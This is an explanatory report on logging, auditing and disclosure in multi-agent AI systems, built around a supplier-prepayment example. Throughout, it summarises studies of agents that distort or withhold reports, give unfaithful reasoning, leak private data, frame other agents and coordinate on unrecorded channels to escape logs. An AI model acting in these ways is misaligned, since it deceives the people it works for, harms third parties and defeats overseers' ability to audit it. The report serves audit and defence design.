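An experiment on deterrence would have to change the audits and penalties while keeping everything else the same, especially the instructions. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, ran seven open-weight models through pairs of conditions that were meant to differ in only one respect. An implied internal rule about how to report the facts raised the share of distorted records from 1.2% to 24.8%. Changing the stakes had mixed effects, and telling the models about the evaluation tended to reduce distortion, but weakly. A careless phrase in the prompt could therefore easily have a larger effect than a penalty.

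For the supplier example, I would expect the following variations to be the informative ones:

- **The chance of detection and the size of the penalty.** Agents should learn both before they report, and the settings should fall on either side of *V*/(*V* + *L*).
- **Names.** Reports should be named in some trials and anonymous in others, in groups of at least four, so that nobody can guess the author.
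- **Consequences.** Some named agents should face a penalty and others none, and the same goes for anonymous ones, whom the experimenter can still penalise privately.
- **The cost of looking.** In some trials the agent should already have the filing date, and in others it should have to pay for it.
- **The hiding places.** Some trials should offer a way to hide the date that audits rarely find.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) already has some of these elements. Agents in its game say how much they will contribute to a group and then decide how much to give. The paper measures deception as the gap between the two amounts. It varies whether a manager can punish, reward or do both, and whether punishment is transparent, hidden or anonymous.

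The experimenter should count false reports as the agents send them, before any audit blocks one. Otherwise a system that only catches lies would look like one that prevents them. All reports should also have the same typed fields and acceptance rule, which would avoid the main ambiguity in the Trader experiment.

If deterrence works, then with a fee of 1,000 euros and a 20% chance of detection, agents should hide late accounts when the penalty is 500 or 2,000 euros and report them when it is 9,000. At a 50% chance of detection, they should hide them only when the penalty is 500. Agents are ignoring the threat if they lie in every setting, and have some other reason for honesty if they never lie.

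The test also needs agents that lie fairly often when nobody checks. Detecting a fall in false reports from 20% to 10%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 200 reports per condition. If only 1% of reports are false to begin with, detecting a fall to 0.5% takes about 4,700 per condition.

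## Checking the disclosures afterwards

The audit rates above assume that an audit finds a hidden risk 80% of the time. A real audit can come close to that only if the agents' records contain what the auditor needs.

Suppose the company prepaid a supplier on 2 December, the supplier failed, and an auditor wants to know why. The work has four steps:

1. Establish that the record is complete and that nobody has altered it.
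2. Work out what each agent knew at each handoff.
3. Compare what the agents wrote with what they did.
4. Score past forecasts against what happened.

### What the record has to contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can defend a verdict. They also propose an "Auditability Card", a short form on which developers state how their system meets each condition and what happens if logs are missing. The company in the supplier example might fill it in like this:

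| Question | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Register queries with the dates returned, messages between agents, payments |
| Which phases of the work does it cover? | Searches, retries and approvals, but not phone calls by the credit manager |
| Which rules can a program check? | No prepayment without a filing date, and none above a 16.7% chance of failure |
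| How far back can the auditor trace responsibility? | From the payment to the research agent, but not to any subcontractor it used |
| What protects the record from changes? | Signed entries, each linked to the one before |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The auditor asks the register and the bank for their copies |

A long log can still lack the information an auditor needs. If the company logs each register query but not the date the register returned, the auditor can't tell whether the research agent hid a late filing. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third possible verdict, alongside "complied" and "violated". They show that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on, the verdict on that rule stays undecidable however many events the system logs.

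Leaving retries out of the log is just as damaging. A purchasing agent could ask for new estimates until one was under 16.7%. If the log held only the last estimate, the payment would look proper.

None of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed met all five conditions. Protection against changes and coverage of the whole run, including retries and handoffs, were the most neglected. Nian and colleagues also give indirect evidence of poor records. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, which suggests carelessness but doesn't measure the quality of the logs.

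Better records seem feasible. Nian and colleagues' tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it, which adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds. It reliably records which agent made the call, but not the full chain of agents behind the request. They acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they haven't yet carried out a complete audit.

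### What hashes, signatures and time stamps prove

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single character of the text produces a different hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = hash(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone changes "3 November" to "3 October" in an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the chain. But anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate that hash and all the later ones, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain whose hashes still match. The company should therefore regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside service.

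A digital signature links an entry to a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, a conceptual paper without experiments, lists what each of these mechanisms can support:

| Mechanism | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The entry matches the version that someone hashed earlier | That the entry is true, or that the log is complete |
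| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the entry | That the signer was honest |
| Outside time stamp | The entry existed no later than the stamped time | When the event happened |

Each of these checks also depends on an assumption, for example that nobody has stolen the key. And a research agent can read the late filing date, then sign the statement "no late filing found", and still pass every check in the table. To show that the statement is false, the auditor needs the tool log or the register's copy of the filing.

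Someone other than the research firm should run that tool log. Brömme points out that evidence is weaker when the same people control the agents, the log and the keys. An AI auditor also needs independent checks, since its signed findings can misrepresent the evidence as easily as a signed report can. Brömme recommends giving such an auditor separate keys and having people check a sample of its findings against the original records.

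### Finding what is missing

An auditor can't see a missing entry, so they need to know how many entries there should be. Brömme defines coverage as

*C* = *M* / *N*

where *N* is the number of events the rules require and *M* is the number of those that the auditor can confirm from the record.

Suppose the bank statement shows 200 prepayments, and each should have four entries: a register query, a report, an estimate and a decision. The auditor therefore expects 800 entries. If 776 are there, coverage is 97%.

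The auditor has to get the expected number of entries from a source outside the log. Suppose five of the 200 payments have no entries. An auditor who counted only the suppliers in the log would expect 780 entries, calculate a coverage of 99.5%, and miss the five payments that most need explaining. Even full coverage shows only that the log contains the expected events. The agents may have done other things that nobody thought to make them record.

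Some information about authorship can survive without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that subtly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens correctly. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was only 21.5 to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The method can't recover a filing date that no agent wrote down, and Nian and colleagues say it doesn't replace good logs.

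### Rebuilding who knew what

The provenance graph shows which sources each report came from. To judge the agents fairly, the auditor also needs to know when each of them received what. For the failed supplier, the log might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Who now has the late filing date |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The research agent queries the register, which returns 3 November | Research agent |
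| 10:09 | The research agent reports "established supplier, no defaults on record" | Research agent |
| 10:11 | The analyst agent reports a 5% chance of failure | Research agent |
| 10:12 | The purchasing agent prepays | Research agent |

The research agent may have had the date and left it out. If the log was complete but had no register query, the research agent never looked for the date. If the 10:09 report included the date, the analyst agent lost it. The auditor can tell these cases apart, although the purchasing agent couldn't.

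The auditor should judge each agent by the information it had at the time. If the register showed 3 October on the day of the payment and a clerk corrected it a week later, the research agent did nothing wrong by reporting an on-time filing.

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) gave language-model judges the whole log of each of 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused, and asked who was at fault. The judges, which probably ran on the older open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B, blamed someone every time, although the prompt explicitly allowed the answer "NONE". A newer model might do better, but the company should include some blameless cases when it tests an automated auditor.

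### Erased evidence and dishonest insiders

Du and Chen propose a stricter system, also called Audita. Agents sign every message and cite the earlier messages they acted on, and the system seals them in batches. After an accident, Audita sorts the messages into verified, suspect and missing. It then reruns the events with particular messages removed to see whether the accident would still have happened. An agent gets a responsibility score of 1 if removing its message alone would have prevented the accident. If two agents each sent a message that was enough to cause it, both get 1/2.

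Audita can detect erased evidence but can't restore it. If someone deletes the research agent's register query after the system has sealed it, the remaining records show that a message is missing and who wrote it, but not what date it contained. Audita therefore gives a range for each agent's responsibility score that covers the possible contents of the missing message. It flagged all 450 simulated deletions, and the range always included the correct score.

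It also rejects forged messages that lack a valid signature. On an unsigned copy of the same records, the forgeries made an innocent agent look responsible in all 450 trials.

An insider with a valid key is harder to deal with because its messages pass every check. For example, the purchasing agent could shift the blame for a bad payment to the analyst agent by paying a failing supplier only if the analyst agent's report arrives, then citing that report as its reason. The report would then be a real cause of the loss, even if the analyst agent did everything right.

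Du and Chen simulated attacks of this kind in 600 incidents, and each time the innocent agent's responsibility score rose to 1. Audita identified the attacker in every incident. It never found the innocent agent culpable, because it also requires proof that the agent broke one of its own registered duties.

This protection depends on the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed the list but kept the facts the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. The company should therefore write down rules such as "report every filing date you read" before anything goes wrong.

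Du and Chen prove that if honest agents can make mistakes, no test based only on the record can clear every agent that followed the rules and also catch every wrong answer that caused harm. To do both, the auditor would have to know the right answers.

Audita also depends on agents communicating only through channels it records. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination to unrecorded channels, 15.7% of the responsibility became invisible, though Audita didn't shift it onto innocent agents. In August 2026, the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

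The evidence for Audita comes entirely from simulations, some in a virtual factory and some in which language models solved school mathematics problems with deliberately introduced faults. In the factory, Audita's scores exactly matched the correct ones, but Du and Chen calculated the correct scores using the same general definition of responsibility that Audita uses. The match shows that the program works as intended, but not that a court or an insurer would agree with its scores. Exact reruns require control over the model and its settings, so Audita can offer only statistical evidence for commercial models that a provider hosts.

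### Comparing words with actions

An agent's messages can be accurate and still give a poor picture of what it does. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) describes a simulated trading firm in which every role ran on Llama-3.3-70B. A founder gave a manager one of five directives, ranging from relaxed to threatening. The manager then reviewed two traders and, in one version, divided 2.0 units of capital between them.

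In that version, explicit threats to withdraw capital appeared in only 0.3% of the manager's 1,140 messages, and in less than 1% under every directive. An auditor who searched the messages for threats might conclude that the founder's pressure had no effect on the traders. But the allocations did differ:

| Founder's directive | Average gap between the traders | Example of such a split |
|---|---|---|
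| No consequences for poor performance | 0.55 | 1.275 and 0.725 |
| Consequences for poor performance | 0.85 | 1.425 and 0.575 |

The manager wasn't necessarily deceiving anyone. In the 21% of reviews that had a clear tone and came with a change in capital, the tone matched the change 68% of the time, more often than by chance. The messages mainly understated how much was at stake.

Zhang and colleagues counted threats with a fixed list of phrases, which missed at least three threats of dismissal. The gap in allocations was largest under the second-harshest directive. Without that directive, the difference between the two groups falls from 0.30 to 0.18 and is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. The experiment used only one model and two traders, so it is best read as an illustration of what an auditor could miss.

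The traders rarely lied about the positions they held. They lied in 4 of 1,200 decisions when the manager allocated capital based on their reports, and in 23 of 1,200 when a fixed rule allocated it based on their actual results, so lying gained them nothing. There were too few lies to show how incentives affected honesty.

Withholding was more common. In 47 and 63 decisions respectively, a trader withheld market information that would have helped the firm. An auditor who checked only whether the traders' statements were true would have missed all of these. The researchers could count them because the simulator recorded what each trader knew and did.

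In the supplier example, the auditor would compare the research agent's reports with its register queries, and the purchasing agent's explanations with the bank statement. If the purchasing agent says it treats all suppliers alike but makes nearly all its exceptions for suppliers vetted by one research firm, the auditor should give more weight to the payments than to its claim.

### Scoring old forecasts

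Outcomes across many cases can reveal hidden risks that a single outcome would not. Suppose the analyst agent gave each of 200 prepaid suppliers a 1.3% chance of failure because the research agent had reported that they filed on time. The auditor would expect two or three failures. If the forecasts were right and the failures independent, there would be only about a 0.5% chance of eight or more.

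Eight failures are about what one would expect if 34 of the 200 had really filed late. The auditor can check this against the filing dates in the register. The failures alone don't prove that the research agent hid anything, because they could have another cause, such as a recession that affected many suppliers at once.

The company may never learn what would have happened if it had prepaid the suppliers it refused. If the analyst agent exaggerates their risk, the mistake can go unnoticed because the company has no prepayment outcomes to compare with the forecasts. The auditor can partly fill this gap with public insolvency records.

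A poorly calibrated forecast can still help the auditor choose which cases to examine. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to predict when traders would withhold information. For the riskiest fifth of decisions, in the version with fixed allocation rules, it predicted withholding 58% of the time, but traders withheld information only 18% of the time. Its ranking of decisions was more useful. Checking the top 5% found 17% of the cases in which withholding had cost the firm money, and 34% when the program could read the traders' private notes. The notes helped to detect withholding in the same round but didn't predict it a round ahead.

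### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act includes record-keeping and information duties, but as of December 2026 they don't yet apply. The record-keeping duty, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The information duty, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13*, requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, and to come with clear instructions.

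An amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed both duties in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Du and Chen overlook the postponement when they describe the record-keeping obligation as already in force.

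Technical standards are late too. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

Neither article specifically covers exchanges between agents. Article 12 could require a high-risk system to log some of them if they are relevant to identifying a risk, but it specifies what a log must contain at minimum only for certain biometric systems. Article 13 protects deployers, which the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* limits to people, companies and other bodies that use an AI system. The company could therefore be a deployer, but its purchasing agent could not.

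The supplier system may not count as high-risk. If the company wants the research and analyst firms to attach a disclosure record to every result and keep the underlying logs, it should write both requirements into their contracts.

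## Deciding how much disclosure is worth its cost

A filing date is worth something to the purchasing agent only if it can change what the agent does. At a prior of 5%, the agent prepays every supplier when it has no date. If it has the dates, it refuses the 23% that filed late and avoids an average loss of about 870 euros on each. The information is therefore worth

0.23 × 870 = 200 euros per supplier

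If the prior probability of failure is 20%, as it is for young firms in the same trade, the agent would refuse to prepay any supplier without the filing dates. With the dates, it can approve the 68% of suppliers that filed on time. Only 5.9% of these fail, so prepaying one gains about 12,900 euros on average, and the information is worth 8,800 euros per supplier considered.

| Prior | Decision without the date | What the date changes | Value per supplier (euros) |
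|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Prepay | Nothing | 0 |
| 5% | Prepay | Refuse those that filed late | 200 |
| 10% | Prepay | Refuse those that filed late | 4,400 |
| 16.7% | Either | Refuse late filers, prepay the rest | 10,000 |
| 20% | Refuse | Prepay those that filed on time | 8,800 |
| 50% | Refuse | Nothing | 0 |

The information is most valuable when the agent is undecided, and has no value when the agent would do the same thing either way. Its value also depends on the date being right. At a prior of 5%, the information is worthless if one in twenty "late" dates is wrong, because the risk then drops below the 16.7% limit.

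### What a record costs

Writing and reading the record costs very little. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Opus prices of $25 per million tokens written and $5 per million read. At those prices, a 500-token record would cost 1.25 cents to write and 0.25 cents each time it is read. Even if the purchasing agent rereads it at twenty successive steps, the total is about 6 cents.

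Disclosure also adds little delay. The prototype in *AID-Guard* (2026) took 1.3 seconds on average to generate an evidence bundle about an agent's action and 42 milliseconds to verify it. *VeriGraph* (2026) reports that building an evidence graph adds running time in evidence-heavy tasks, but that verification requires no extra model calls.

Typed messages can be shorter and faster than prose. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) reports an experiment with small local models in which replacing prose with structured fields cut the average exchange from 1,215 to 765 tokens and from 24 to 14 seconds, with no detectable loss of quality.

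Most of the cost comes from checking. If an audit costs 50 euros and the company audits 41.7% of reports, it pays an average of about 21 euros per report, hundreds of times the cost of the text. Good records reduce this cost somewhat. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, gave an auditing agent a map of which agents, tools and documents had interacted. With the map, the agent read 21.9% fewer tokens and still found all 44 known failures.

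Disclosure with audits is clearly worth paying for when its value is 200 euros per supplier, and far more so at 8,800 euros. But for an order a hundredth of the size, the filing date is worth only 2 euros at a prior of 5%, and the same auditing would cost 20 euros. On small orders, the company would do better to accept the risk or to have a program check only the filing date in the register, which costs almost nothing.

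### What to send and what to keep available

The value of disclosing an item is the chance that it changes the receiver's decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does. Since sending text uses few resources, agents should disclose whatever could change that decision and keep the rest available on request.

Sending everything can hurt performance. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compares ways of passing work along a chain of agents. Passing on the full reasoning used the most tokens and performed clearly worse than the best alternatives. Sending only the conclusion did badly in a different setting, where two agents had to combine what each had seen. In *ReasModel* (2026), a system for mathematical modelling, a coordinating agent passes on the decisions, constraints and rejected alternatives that the next agent needs, along with an index showing where to find the underlying files.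 It was designed this way partly because agents had misread intermediate reasoning in full transcripts as final decisions.

The word "could" in the rule has to cover combinations of findings. Suppose there are two independent warning signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Either one alone puts a typical supplier's risk at 13.6%, which doesn't change the decision. Together they raise it to 32.1%, and prepaying then loses about 18,600 euros on average. If two research agents each found one sign and applied the rule only to their own finding, both would leave it out. Even four signs with a ratio of 1.4 each are together just enough to change the decision. A research agent can account for this by listing the larger items and adding one line with the combined ratio of the rest.

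"Available on request" has a weakness of its own, which is that agents may not ask. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had four models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. In 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when it was free. When it cost 60 points, they did so much less often:

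| Model | Inspected at a cost of 60 points |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% |
| o3 | 18% |

Some of this was sensible. If every problem led to a failed launch, paying 60 points to avoid a loss of 150 would make sense only when the chance of a problem was above 40%. But the models paid little attention to that chance. Across the wider set of scenarios, raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. (Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios because inspection had been low in them before, so the rates in the table may overstate the problem.)

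The company should therefore ensure that an agent loses nothing by making a request. It can also take the choice away from the agent in close cases, for example by having software fetch the full record whenever the estimated risk is between 10% and 25%.

### Reasons that did not drive the decision

An agent may also send its reasons, which are harder to trust than its evidence. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models in *Lie to Me* and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an agent that received only the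 answer would usually not know about the hint.

The models in Tafveez's test left out influences too. In cases chosen because the decision might go either way, describing the evidence as a named report instead of scattered records changed 48 to 80% of decisions, but only 20 to 68% of the models' explanations mentioned this. Sonnet 4.6 also made the opposite mistake with a higher probability of a problem, mentioning it in at least 92% of its explanations but changing its decision in only 30% of those cases.

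*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training models to reason more briefly, which saves compute, mostly made their explanations less faithful. The main cause was that the models became less consistent, and an inconsistent model's behaviour can't be reliably predicted from any explanation it gives.

Changing one fact and rerunning the agent can test a stated reason as well as expose unlisted assumptions. Karvonen and colleagues built a program that does this. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 runs about the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. When the program renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one run of 30, so the names had probably caused it. A full investigation involves 5 to 15 such edits and costs 1 to 2 dollars, or less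 than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help predict the results of these edits.

When a prepayment puts 100,000 euros at risk, a 2-dollar check is easily worth it. The company could replace the late filing date with an on-time one and rerun the analyst agent several times. If the estimate hardly changes, the late accounts weren't the real reason for it. The purchasing agent can still act on the filing number and the likelihood ratio, since they support the estimate whether or not the analyst agent relied on them.

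### Private data and commercial secrets

A fuller record also leaves more information to leak. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty researchers to try for two weeks to misuse agents that had email accounts. One agent refused to tell a stranger the social security number in its owner's email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number, bank account and medical details unredacted. Another agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 email records, then the text of nine messages. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, which is well behind today's best models.

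Newer models also leak information in chains of agents. Ma and colleagues had an agent relay requests from staff to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs across ten models from seven companies, restricted information reached someone who wasn't allowed to see it. The specialist never checked what the requester was entitled to see, though it could have. The relaying agent rarely stopped improper disclosures, passing on 70 of the specialist's 73.

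Ma and colleagues changed the software so that each request carried the original requester's permissions all the way to the specialist. Telling the agents to be careful would have left the same agents to decide what to disclose. In 20 new runs with one model, nothing leaked and the requester got a response every time.

Commercial secrets need different care because disclosing them can weaken a company's bargaining position even when it harms no individual. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a supplier agent and a purchasing agent negotiate a price under two sets of costs. The supplier took its largest shares of the available gain, 56% and 68%, when it knew the buyer's maximum price. The experiment had few runs, and smaller hints about the buyer's position had mixed effects.

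The disclosure record for the supplier example contains exactly this sort of secret. Suppose the supplier's sales agent learned that the company puts the risk at 5% and a failure at 100,000 euros. It could work out that prepaying is worthwhile for any discount above about 5,260 euros:

0.95 × 5,260 ≈ 0.05 × 100,000

It could then cut its offer from 20,000 euros to just above that figure, taking nearly all of the 14,000 euros the company expected to gain. The leak would cost the company far more than the 200 euros the filing date is worth.

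The company should also keep the 16.7% limit from the research firm, because a firm that knows the limit can leave out just enough bad news to get under it. Withholding the limit makes the disclosure rule harder to apply, since the firm can't judge which facts would change the company's decision. The company can solve this by giving the firm a fixed list of facts to report on every supplier.

### Deferring to rank

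Extra evidence is wasted if the receiver defers to whoever sounds most important. Huang and colleagues built a chain of five agents to choose a medical treatment. The second agent recommended the right plan, which matched the guidelines, and the third, a senior clinician with biased views, recommended the wrong one. The last two agents chose the right plan in all ten runs. When their instructions added that the third agent was highly experienced, they chose the wrong plan in all ten, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be wrong.

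That is one artificial case, but Ma and colleagues found a milder version with newer models. Agents investigating a technical failure wrongly blamed an outside vendor in 1.7% of runs when an intern had accused it, and in 20% when the accuser was a vice president with power over the investigator. The agents also opened fewer evidence records when the vice president made the accusation. Four of the ten models never blamed the vendor. A small follow-up suggested that the vice president's power mattered rather than the title, although the difference could have been due to chance.

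Confidence scores can mislead in the same way. Prakash found that an agent's combined answers were worse with noisy, unverified scores than with none.

One remedy is to require evidence before a conclusion can take effect. Ma and colleagues added an independent check of the evidence before the investigating agent could file its official report, and in 20 new runs with one model, the agent never wrongly blamed the vendor. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) proposes separating checkable items, such as tool outputs and signed sensor readings, from persuasive language. The company could also hide rank and use neutral labels such as "agent 2", which would still give the purchasing agent what it needs to tell whether two estimates came from the same agent.

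### When sharing makes agents alike

If agents see one another's conclusions too early, their later agreement means less, because an agent that simply adopts another's answer adds no new evidence.

Huang and colleagues tested this with a false news story. Seven agents searched popular outlets, where the story was widespread, and three searched specialist sources that refuted it. All ten could read one another's messages, and a summarising agent, which made the final decision, accepted the false story in six of ten runs. In another experiment, about repairing a phone, the moderator tended to side with the majority whether it was right or wrong. A moderator that started out in favour of the correct repair changed its mind in every run when seven analysts outnumbered the three engineers who knew the cause. When the engineers were in the majority, a moderator that started out wrong usually changed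 its mind too.

A shared false belief can be hard to correct. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the Australian government commissioned, describes an experiment in which an agent invented a contact list. A second agent then created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and become corrupted. They kept trying to recover it even after people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed.

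Controlling when agents share their conclusions preserves the value of independent work and still lets the agents combine their evidence. Each research agent can submit its findings to a sealed log before it sees any other agent's, and the system can then reveal them all. Huang and colleagues also suggest requiring a minority report, so that counterevidence isn't lost in the summary, and limiting the total weight of agents that rely on related sources. Gradient Institute recommends using different models and saving earlier states so the system can return to them.

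### When the agents have different owners

All of this is easier if one company controls every agent. Gradient Institute distinguishes three situations:

- **One organisation runs everything.** It can inspect any agent and impose any format.
- **Several organisations agree on rules.** The agreement can include duties to disclose, testing requirements, common standards and a way to settle disputes.
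- **Agents meet in the open.** No central authority exists, and an agent may not know who controls the other side.

The supplier example belongs in the second group as soon as outside firms run the research and analyst agents. The contract then has to specify which fields their disclosure records must include. According to Prakash, Google's A2A, a widely known protocol for messages between agents, reports whether a task is complete but has no standard field for recording where a result came from. His proposed alternative adds fields for the model that produced the result, its confidence, how that confidence was estimated, and whether anyone verified the result.

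A contract should also specify who keeps the evidence. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes evidence bundles that let one organisation check another's messages later without contacting it, provided someone has kept the bundle. The method doesn't protect against stolen keys, collusion between the parties that produce the evidence, or an honest agent's mistaken judgement.

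Gradient Institute sees two options for a company whose agent operates in an open environment. The company can restrict the agent to narrow tasks with few permissions, or let it deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The second option requires identity registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely established. Until they are, the purchasing agent should treat an unknown agent's record as leads to check and rely only on facts it can confirm elsewhere, such as a filing number in the public register.

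### What early adopters want

The 13 early adopters interviewed in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, all from one large technology company, disagreed about how much to show and to whom. Several thought detailed visibility was mainly for developers, who need it to find faults, and that ordinary users would get more from a summary. One had tested showing users the model's own confidence estimate and had considered letting them hide answers below a confidence level they chose. Another wanted products to list what they can't do.

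The catch-22 in the title is about timing. One participant said that businesses need transparency to rely on these systems long term, but first want proof that the systems work at all. Another observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency "when things don't go as expected".

By then it may be too late to request a record, because the agents may never have made one. A company can avoid this problem by saving everything from the first day and deciding later who can read it. This takes little storage. At the size of the AID-Guard bundle (3,961 bytes), records for 1,000 suppliers take up about 4 megabytes.

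### Partial disclosure

Most of these conflicts arise from giving every reader the same record. The company can divide it up instead:

| Reader | Receives | Doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Estimate, prior, likelihood ratios, filing number, alternatives | Rank of the agents, full search logs |
| Research firm | List of facts to report | The 16.7% limit, other firms' findings before it submits its own |
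| Supplier | The facts recorded about it, so that it can correct them | The estimate, the limit, the company's expected loss |
| Auditor | Everything | |

This works only if software enforces it, given how readily agents forwarded restricted information in the experiments above.

Summaries are the riskiest form of partial disclosure. Ma and colleagues followed a requested discount through a chain of sales documents. The first summary misstated how tentative or official the information was in 137 of 146 cases, and in 38 of 150 runs the final email to the customer was wrong about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Their repairs eliminated four of the five kinds of failure, but this kind still occurred three times in 20 new runs. Agents should therefore record doubt in typed fields that no later agent may rewrite, and a program can compare those fields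 with the full record before the message is sent.

The supplier might consider some evidence, such as its bank statements, too sensitive to show the company. Storing the statements with an auditor for later inspection would discourage the supplier from lying, but it wouldn't help the purchasing agent, which has to decide now. A trusted auditor could instead read them immediately and send only a likelihood ratio, which the purchasing agent can combine with its prior. The auditor would also need the company's other evidence, because some warning signs, such as mismatched account numbers, appear only when the evidence is combined.
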